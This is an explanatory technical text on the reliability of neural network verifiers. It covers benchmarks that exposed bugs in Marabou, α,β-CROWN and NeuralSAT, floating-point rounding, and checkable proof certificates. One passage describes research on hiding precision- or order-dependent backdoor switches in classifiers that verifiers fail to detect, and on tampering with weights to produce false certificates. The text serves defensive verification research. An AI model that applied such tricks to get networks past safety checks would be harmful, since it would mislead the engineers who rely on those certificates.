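The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library both use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a window over its input and averages the values inside it. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by exactly its own width, so it returned wrong bounds, without a warning, when the window moved by a different distance. The library's developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases, and both verifiers incorporated the fix. For Marabou, the exact cause is unknown, but its developers suspect a problem in how the 2023 version works with Gurobi's quadratic programming engine.

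A count of zero false proofs can mean little, because a verifier that always times out never produces one. The 2024 version of Marabou proved none of the ordinary boxes (those without a planted violation) on the tanh and average-pooling networks, so the absence of false proofs there is weak evidence. It is more reassuring on the simplest convolutional networks, where Marabou proved 45% of the ordinary boxes. None of the seven configurations produced a false proof on the 137 violations planted in plain ReLU networks without pooling, the kind of network for which Marabou is most often used.

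Zhou and colleagues also tested how large a bug must be for the benchmark to detect it. They altered α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to skip a random share of their subproblems, then ran both on four of the convolutional networks. The first false proof appeared when the share reached 38–45%. They present this as evidence that the benchmark works, but it also means a verifier that skipped a third of its subproblems would have passed on these networks. Passing the benchmark therefore rules out gross errors much better than subtle ones.

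### Mutated queries and logical formulas

Another way to look for bugs is to give several verifiers the same query and see whether they disagree. In *DeepGalaxy*, Xie and Zhang (2022) started with one network for recognizing handwritten digits and one robustness query, then randomly altered both by adding noise to weights, shuffling or switching neurons, and changing constants in the query. They ran each altered version on three verifiers (Marabou, ERAN and Neurify) and counted any crash or disagreement as a possible bug.

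Xie and Zhang reported two bugs in Marabou, two in ERAN and one in Neurify. ERAN's developers confirmed both of theirs and fixed one. Nobody had confirmed the Marabou bugs when the paper appeared, and Xie and Zhang don't say whether they were wrong answers or crashes, so these reports are weak evidence about Marabou's reliability. The method can also miss bugs when verifiers share a faulty component, because they can agree on a wrong answer, as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did on the average-pooling networks.

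Queries built from logical formulas need no comparison because their answers are known in advance. Kaulen and colleagues describe the SAT ReLU benchmark, which contains 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas. Half of the formulas are satisfiable, so the benchmark can expose both wrong unsat and wrong sat answers.

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, explain the encoding in their own version of the benchmark. As in the NP-completeness proof above, each input v between 0 and 1 stands for a logical variable, but its negation is simply 1 − v, and the network has two outputs:

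- For every clause, a hidden node computes ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of the clause's terms. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these nodes, which at inputs of 0 and 1 equals 1 minus the number of false clauses.
- The second output adds up v − ReLU(2v − 1) over all the inputs. It is 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1.

The query is satisfiable if some input makes the first output 1 and the second 0. To get a satisfiable formula, Manino and colleagues choose a solution and then add only clauses that it satisfies. To get an unsatisfiable one, they start with the contradiction "v1 and not v1", pick a clause c, and replace it with "c or w" and "c or not w". Together, the two new clauses are equivalent to c, so repeating this step keeps the formula contradictory but makes the contradiction harder to see.

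Rounding is unlikely to explain a wrong answer on these queries, because if the formula is unsatisfiable, the first output is at most 0 at every input made up of zeros and ones, and the query requires 1. But the networks contain only ReLUs and weighted sums, so the benchmark could not have exposed the errors on pooling, tanh or transformers.

### Tests of software verifiers

Manino and colleagues included these networks in NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 short C programs that contain anything from a single activation function to a whole network. Each program has a property that is already known to hold or fail, and 450 of the properties hold. They ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on every program, allowing 15 minutes of processor time per run. Unlike Marabou, these tools analyse the code itself, including its rounding.

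About 11% of the runs ended in a correct verdict, 3% in an incorrect one, and the rest in none. Of the 1,018 definite verdicts, 225 (22%) were wrong. The 3% figure makes the tools look more reliable than they were because it includes the runs without a verdict, which could not be wrong.

All but ten of these errors were false alarms, which would mean keeping a safe region as unsafe. Three tools produced false alarms. CBMC had the most, with 121, followed by Pinaka with 82. Many came from programs that call standard mathematical functions, such as the exponential, whose code the verifiers did not have. When Manino and colleagues supplied that code from one open-source library, nearly all the false alarms from CBMC and Pinaka on those programs disappeared. The other ten errors were false proofs, all from a tool called PeSCo on the SAT ReLU networks.

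Known answers also exposed a fault in ESBMC, another of the eight tools. An older version returned 295 wrong verdicts on the benchmark because of an error in an algorithm unrelated to neural networks. ESBMC's developers discovered the problem only after an earlier edition of NeuroCodeBench appeared, and ESBMC's 2024 version returned no wrong verdicts.

### When the deployed network rounds differently

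Computers usually store numbers in a floating-point format with 32 or 64 bits and round the result of each operation to the nearest number the format can hold. The order of operations can therefore change the result. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, because 2^53 + 1 is rounded to 2^53, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1.

The same thing can happen at the border of an unsafe region. At the input (0.56, 0.65), the second hidden node of the toy network is 0 and the output is exactly 0.56 + 0.65 − 1 = 0.21, which is unsafe. A 64-bit program that adds from left to right gets 0.20999999999999996, which is safe. If it subtracts 1 from 0.65 first, it gets 0.21000000000000008, which is unsafe. This corner is the only violation in the box [0.5, 0.56] × [0.6, 0.65], so the order in which the program adds the three numbers determines whether the region is a true positive on the deployed network.

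Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, gave an early demonstration on image classifiers. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on Gurobi, and worked in three steps:

1. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no small change to its pixels would alter the label.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the image in that box that came closest to a different label.
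3. They changed this image's pixels by tiny random amounts, around two ten-millionths at a time, until the network as it actually ran gave a different label.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 64 images, 32 from each of two collections, using five of PyTorch's methods for running the network. In 82 of the 320 cases they found an image that refuted the proof. The weights were the same each time, but the success rate depended heavily on the method. They succeeded in 8 of 64 cases with matrix multiplication on a GPU and in 32 of 64 with Winograd convolution, a faster method with larger rounding errors. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary queries, because the two researchers chose images at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove.

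*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) provides better evidence about ordinary inputs. Murray tested a certifier that calculates in exact fractions and whose code has been formally proved correct, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network. For three normally trained image classifiers, he attacked every certified test image at the usual perturbation size and refuted none of the certificates.

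He then tampered with the weights of the handwritten-digit network. He added a million to every node in the last hidden layer and adjusted the output layer to cancel the effect. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding such large numbers discards digits that the answer depends on. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, at least 24 of them falsely. On a network for small colour photographs, the same change produced at least 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total.

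An attacker can make a network's behaviour depend on the computer that runs it. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built a hidden switch from the sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. When triggered, the switch makes the network give wrong labels, and its accuracy falls from 98.11% to 0.11%. Another switch depends on the order of addition. On one GPU, the network with that switch scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

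Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN. All eight missed the switch based on precision and the hardest of the three based on order, which none of the tested computers happened to trigger, but they all detected the easiest of the three. Marabou wasn't tested, but Murray lists it among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations.

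For a normally trained network, rounding is a danger mainly when the largest output in the box is very close to the threshold. If the network comes from an untrusted source, an unsat answer guarantees much less.

Rounding can also turn a correct sat result into a false alarm. Manino and colleagues translated two VNN-COMP benchmarks into C and reran the counterexamples that verifiers in the competition had found. For 2 of the 208 violated properties, none of the counterexamples worked on the compiled network.

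### What the remedies cost

One remedy is *outward rounding*, in which the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its own rounding cannot exclude a real violation. It can widen the bounds further to allow for rounding in the deployed network. Looser bounds mean that the verifier proves less and leaves more boxes unknown.

Murray measured this loss for ERAN, one of the few verifiers that account for the network's rounding, and for a certifier of his own. The table gives the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the tool can prove robust:

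| Images | ERAN, exact arithmetic | ERAN, 32-bit rounding | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, 32-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 97.1% | 96.7% | 95.4% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 49.4% | 17.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 41.3% | 3.0% | 36.0% | 27.5% |
| EMNIST, 62 characters | 74.5% | 52.1% | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| EMNIST, 47 characters | 54.5% | 0.7% | 71.3% | 70.1% |

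ERAN would lose even more if it accounted for every 32-bit rounding error, but Murray's version leaves some out. His own certifier loses much less because it adds a single allowance for rounding to the final comparison instead of widening the bounds at every multiplication. However, it can only prove that a label stays the same within a given distance of an input, so it can't answer an arbitrary query about a box. Neither tool lost anything when the network ran in 64-bit arithmetic.

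Outward rounding also has to match how the deployed network calculates. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds computed in one order of addition can miss results that another order produces. They suggest that a verifier could be sound in practice if the deployed network always used the same known order, precision and rounding rules. That is possible, but *TAO* (2025) notes that systems that make networks give identical results across GPUs are slower and take more engineering work.

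Verifying the compiled program avoids the mismatch, provided that the verifier interprets the code as the machine does, but this approach scales poorly. ESBMC, which solved the most programs in NeuroCodeBench 2.0 without a wrong verdict, solved 162 of 912. It solved 16 of the 108 queries in one group about small networks, and ten of those 16 involved networks with four nodes per layer. In another group of 296 queries, about controllers with 64 to 256 nodes per layer, CBMC solved 80 and no other verifier solved any. Specialised verifiers, by contrast, now routinely solve queries on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each.

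Jia and Rinard suggest changing the network instead. If its weights and activations can take only values on a coarse grid, the program can round each result back to the grid. This removes all numerical error, so the verifier and the deployed network compute the same function. The network must be designed for this, and in 2020 researchers knew much less about how to train and verify such networks robustly.

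The easiest remedy is to add a safety margin, which requires no changes to Marabou. Instead of searching box C for outputs of 0.21 or more, the user searches for outputs of 0.209 or more. The answer is still unsat, and in 64-bit arithmetic the toy network's rounding errors are trillions of times smaller than the margin. To protect the label "wholly unsafe", the user also needs to widen the safe-point query to cover outputs of up to 0.211. The drawback is that the search for violations now returns sat for a box whose largest output is 0.2095, although the box contains no violation, and the user has to mark it as borderline.

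Jia and Rinard reject margins as a general solution because a margin guarantees nothing without a proven bound on the rounding errors. In their hardest successful case, the starting image was on the right side of the border by 0.00032, so a margin of 0.000001 would have been too small. An attacker can also enlarge the errors at will, as Murray's tampered networks show.

The objection is decisive for untrusted networks, but less so for a small controller that the user has trained normally. The user can run such a network in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic on many inputs from the box, find the largest difference between the outputs, and set the margin well above it. That difference is only an estimate, since an untested input may have a larger error, but the margin protects against the errors that ordinary rounding is likely to cause. It does not protect against bugs in the verifier, which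 can cause errors of any size.

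## Witnesses and proofs that a second program can check

A user can check each answer with a second, simpler program to guard against bugs in the verifier and rounding errors. For a sat answer, that program is the network itself, and an unsafe output at the witness confirms the answer without any need to trust the verifier. An unsat answer covers infinitely many inputs, so running the network can't confirm it, and the verifier has to supply a proof for the second program to check.

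A proof of unsat can be enormous. A witness for an ACAS Xu query is five numbers, but in one set of tests on those networks, Marabou's proofs of unsat averaged about 300,000 lists of numbers. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) point out in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* that a way of always producing short proofs of unsat would show that NP = coNP. Whether NP = coNP is a major open question, and the answer may well be no.

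Witnesses are enough to show that a candidate region is mixed, but the labels "wholly safe" and "wholly unsafe" both depend on an unsat answer, so they need a proof.

### Replaying a witness

Replaying a witness takes four steps:

1. Round the witness to the number format that the network uses, and check that every coordinate still lies within the bounds of the box.
2. Run the deployed network on that point.
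3. Test the output against the original unsafe condition, not a version that someone loosened or tightened for the solver.
4. Record the margin by which the output meets the condition.

The rounding in the first step can push a point out of the box. The upper limit on x2 in box C is 0.6, but the nearest 32-bit floating-point number is about 0.60000002. If a witness lies on that edge, its x2 value should be rounded down to the next 32-bit number, about 0.59999996, before the network runs.

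The choice of program matters in the second step because a borderline witness may pass in one program and fail in another. For a real system, the user should run this step in the program that will be used in service. If that program rescales sensor readings before they reach the network, the user should give it the raw readings that correspond to the witness, so that the check also covers the rescaling.

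Replay also catches some bookkeeping errors. Wu and colleagues describe how Marabou's preprocessor merges and removes variables, so it has to keep a map from the old variables to the new ones to recover a solution. A mistake in that map could make the witness wrong even when the sat answer is correct.

The margin for the toy network is y − 0.21. If several inequalities must hold together, as for φ3, the margin is the smallest of their individual margins. Suppose Marabou returns (0.605, 0.605) as the witness for box B. In exact arithmetic the output there is 0.21, a violation with a margin of zero. A 64-bit program gets 0.20999999999999996, so the replay fails. The user can then run the query again with a higher threshold, such as y ≥ 0.3. Box B contains points that meet it, such as (0.7, 0.7), where y = 0.4 is far enough above 0.21 that rounding doesn't change the result.

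A failed replay removes the evidence that the box is unsafe but doesn't prove that the box is safe, so its label goes back to "unknown" until another search finds a valid witness or a verifier proves that there is none.

### A certificate for box C

For an unsat answer, Marabou can produce a *certificate*, a tree that copies the case splits of its search. Each leaf is a case that the solver closed using linear constraints alone, and the certificate has to show that those constraints contradict each other.

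By Farkas' lemma, if a set of linear constraints has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives a plainly false statement. Finding the weights may take a long run of the simplex method, but a second program can check them using only multiplication and addition.

The certificate for box C has one split, on h1, and two leaves. In the branch where h1 is active, these constraints and weights are enough:

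| Constraint | Weight |
|---|---|
| y ≥ 0.21 | 1 |
| y = x1 + x2 − 1 − h2 | 1 |
| h2 ≥ x1 − x2 | 1 |
| x2 ≤ 0.6 | 2 |

The equation and the limit on h2 give y ≤ 2·x2 − 1. Adding twice the limit on x2 gives y ≤ 0.2, which with y ≥ 0.21 gives the contradiction 0.21 ≤ 0.2. In the other branch, h1 = 0, so y = −h2 ≤ 0, which gives the contradiction 0.21 ≤ 0.

Marabou stores the same argument more compactly. It keeps weights only for the equations, and the checker works out which bounds to use. With the extra variables a1 and a2 that Marabou adds for the two ReLUs, the equations are:

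```
e1:  x1 + x2 - 1 - z1 = 0
e2:  x1 - x2 - z2     = 0
e3:  h1 - h2 - y      = 0
e4:  h1 - z1 - a1     = 0
e5:  h2 - z2 - a2     = 0
```

The list of weights for a leaf is its *Farkas vector*. For the active branch it is (1, −1, 1, −1, 1), which combines the equations into

2·x2 − 1 + a1 − a2 − y = 0

The checker uses the upper bounds of x2 and a1 and the lower bounds of a2 and y to compute the largest value the left side can take, as in bound propagation. In this branch a1 is 0, so the largest value is 1.2 − 1 + 0 − 0 − 0.21 = −0.01. The left side is therefore always negative and cannot equal zero, so the branch has no solution. For the inactive branch, the vector is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), and the largest value of h1 − h2 − y is −0.21.

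The weights don't have to be exact. If rounding in the solver changed the second weight from −1 to −0.999, the largest value would be −0.0098, which is still negative, so the weights would still be a proof. Errors made during the search are therefore harmless as long as the final check is accurate.

The checker must also confirm that the root of the tree matches the query and that the branches at each split are the two phases of a ReLU in the network. Otherwise, a verifier that skipped half the cases could still produce a valid-looking certificate.

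### Lemmas for derived bounds

Some bounds follow from a ReLU and not from any equation, so a Farkas vector alone cannot justify them. The certificate records each of these bounds as a *lemma*, which contains the starting bound, a Farkas vector for it, the new bound, and the rule that derives the new bound from the starting one. The checker accepts only rules on an agreed list.

Box C offers an example. By e3, h1 equals y + h2, so h1 is at least 0.21 in any solution. A ReLU with a positive output is active, so a1 must be 0. With this lemma, the vector (1, −1, 1, −1, 1) refutes the whole query without a split. (The bounds worked out earlier for box C ran only forwards from the inputs, which is why they left h1 undecided.)

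A search can tighten bounds many thousands of times, and storing a separate justification for every step would use too much memory. Isac and colleagues instead keep two vectors for each variable, one for its current upper bound and one for its current lower bound. Whenever linear reasoning improves a bound, they update its vector to record how the new bound follows directly from the input bounds, the splits and the lemmas.

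### The first evaluation on ACAS Xu

Isac and colleagues tested this version of Marabou in 2022 on 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each. Marabou returned unsat on 113 of the 180 queries, and every leaf passed the check for 97 of those 113. The proofs had over 1.46 million leaves, of which 77 failed, or about one in 19,000.

A leaf that fails the check may still be unsat, because the solver can record bad weights for a true conclusion. Isac and colleagues passed the 77 failed leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic. It proved each one unsat in under 20 seconds. The splits had already made these cases much simpler than whole ACAS Xu queries, most of which general-purpose solvers had failed to solve. The cvc5 results confirmed the 16 affected answers, which therefore depend partly on cvc5 being correct.

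Producing the proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, and checking them usually took considerably less time than solving the queries. The 5.7% figure understates the overhead because the experiments switched off several bound-tightening methods for which Marabou could not yet produce proofs, and a user who needs a certificate has to do without those methods too.

### Removing what the proof does not use

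Memory limited proof production more than time did. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) ran 180 ACAS Xu queries with a 16-gigabyte memory limit, and the existing proof-producing version of Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of them. Most of what it stored was unnecessary, because Marabou records lemmas as it finds them, before it can determine whether the proof will need them.

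The method works backwards from each leaf. The sum for box C uses only the upper bounds of x2 and a1 and the lower bounds of a2 and y. Marabou can therefore delete a lemma about any other bound unless another leaf or lemma uses it.

Some of the remaining lemmas can also be removed if the sum is far enough below zero. If the unsafe threshold were 0.4, the sum for box C would be at most −0.2 with the lemma that a1 = 0. Without the lemma, a1 could be as large as 0.1 and the sum as large as −0.1, which is still a contradiction, so the proof wouldn't need the lemma. With the real threshold of 0.21, removing the lemma would raise the upper bound on the sum from −0.01 to 0.09, so the proof needs it.

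The table gives averages for the variant that also considers how many further lemmas each deletion would make unnecessary. Proof size is the number of vectors, counting both leaves and lemmas.

| Benchmark | Proof size, before → after | Checking time in seconds, before → after | Change in verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 53,145 | 66.4 → 8.2 | +8.4% |
| Control certificates | 163,592 → 51,493 | 13.8 → 2.8 | +20.2% |
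| CORA (digits) | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,633 → 365 | +10% |
| Wine classifier | 55,343 → 34,847 | 2.7 → 1.9 | −1.4% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,027 | 0.32 → 0.11 | +7.3% |
| SafeNLP | 55,067 → 10,063 | 5.9 → 1.0 | +8.1% |

Checking isn't always faster than the search. In the CORA figures, checking before minimisation took longer than the search, which averaged 1,278 seconds.

On ACAS Xu, the backward analysis alone worked best. It eliminated the memory failures and raised the number of unsat answers from 82 to 107. The variants that then removed more lemmas produced smaller proofs on average but finished fewer queries.

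Even with the backward analysis, 29 of the 180 queries timed out after five hours on a single processor. In the 2024 competition, without proofs and on a larger machine, Marabou solved nearly all of the ACAS Xu queries in under two minutes each. With two gigabytes of memory, the best proof-producing variant proved 219 SafeNLP sentence boxes safe, about half as many as the leading tools did in 2026. So producing a certificate is much harder in practice than the few per cent added by the bookkeeping would suggest.

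### Checkers with their own proof of correctness

Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes. It can therefore make rounding errors of its own, and it might contain bugs.

In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues describe a replacement checker written in Imandra, a language for both running programs and proving theorems about them. Their checker uses exact arithmetic. They also proved that if it accepts a certificate, the query at the root of the tree has no solution. As in the soundness argument for the search itself, any solution would have to lie in some leaf, and that leaf's Farkas vector rules it out.

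They tested it on 276 proofs for a vehicle-collision predictor with 137 ReLUs and 180 proofs for a robot controller with 32. Both checkers accepted all 456. Average times per query were:

| Network | Marabou's search | Built-in checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision predictor | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot controller | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

Exact checking took nearly five times as long as the search and hundreds or thousands of times as long as the built-in check. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the slowness to exact arithmetic and to storing the data in simple lists, though it should be possible to replace at least the lists. The tests left out 50 proofs of five megabytes or more, so they show little about how the checker would perform on the largest ACAS Xu proofs.

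The theorem doesn't yet cover lemmas derived from ReLUs. The Imandra checker can process these lemmas, but Desmartin and colleagues had not proved that part of the checker correct, and they turned the lemmas off for the tests. For box C, the theorem would cover the certificate with one split and two leaves, but not the shorter one that uses a lemma. This is a serious gap because large queries depend on these lemmas.

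### Proofs from other verifiers

Marabou's certificates cover only networks that Marabou can handle. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (NeurIPS 2025) describes APTP, a proof format that works with several branch-and-bound verifiers. An APTP proof records only the splits, not the network's weights. The checker confirms that every split has both branches, builds its own description of the network, and uses Gurobi to show that each leaf has no solution.

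*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* adapts NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN to write proofs that a separate program can check. The paper tests 400 unsatisfiable robustness queries on 16 image classifiers, with a 1,000-second limit for solving and checking together. It reports that NeuralSAT and the new checker finished 363 queries, while Marabou and its own checker finished 70, only one of them on a convolutional network. Marabou's slower search probably explains some of that gap, since the limit includes solving time.

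The APTP checker is faster but gives weaker evidence, because its correctness proof assumes that Gurobi, which uses floating-point arithmetic, is right. Gurobi was also the solver involved when Marabou's competition version wrongly returned unsat on transformers. The checker would catch a verifier that skipped cases or computed bad bounds, but it could miss an error in Gurobi.

One remedy is to keep the weights and check them exactly. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes that solvers export these weights as fractions, so that a small program can check each step without rounding. α,β-CROWN already computes something similar. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) classes α,β-CROWN's evidence for each part of the search as a dual solution, a set of weights that proves a bound. *TorchLean* (2026) uses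 Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to check the bounds and certificates exported by outside verifiers, which it treats as untrusted.

### What a certificate leaves uncovered

Marabou starts producing proofs only after preprocessing, so an error in preprocessing can lead to a valid certificate for the wrong set of constraints. If preprocessing alone decides the query, Marabou produces no certificate, as happened with some of Desmartin and colleagues' test queries. It would also happen with the safe-point query on box A, where h1 is at least 0.6 and h2 is at most 0.2. The output is then at least 0.4, so preprocessing rules out an output of 0.21 or less without a search. A user can usually repeat a calculation this simple independently.

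The proof also does not cover the translation of the network file. If Marabou misreads a layer, the certificate will be about a different network. The user can test for this by fixing every input to a chosen value, having Marabou compute the output, and comparing it with the deployed network's output. Agreement at many points makes a gross error unlikely. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) argues for a more thorough solution: building verified checkers into specification languages such as Vehicle. Even a perfect translation would describe the network in exact arithmetic, so the deployed network's rounding would still need a separate margin.

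Some of Marabou's features, including parallel solving, don't work with proof production, according to Wu and colleagues. Marabou also produces no proofs for its approximations of curved functions such as the sigmoid, and as of 2025 it did not yet support proofs for the layer-by-layer bound analysis that it runs by default. It therefore makes sense to run all the candidate boxes in the faster default mode first, and to request proofs only where a wrong unsat would have serious consequences, such as for a box that an engineer is about to drop from a list of dangerous regions.

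Finally, a certificate can't show that the query matches what the user meant to check. If a typo makes the box empty, the contradictory bounds are by themselves a valid proof of unsat, and any correct checker will accept it.
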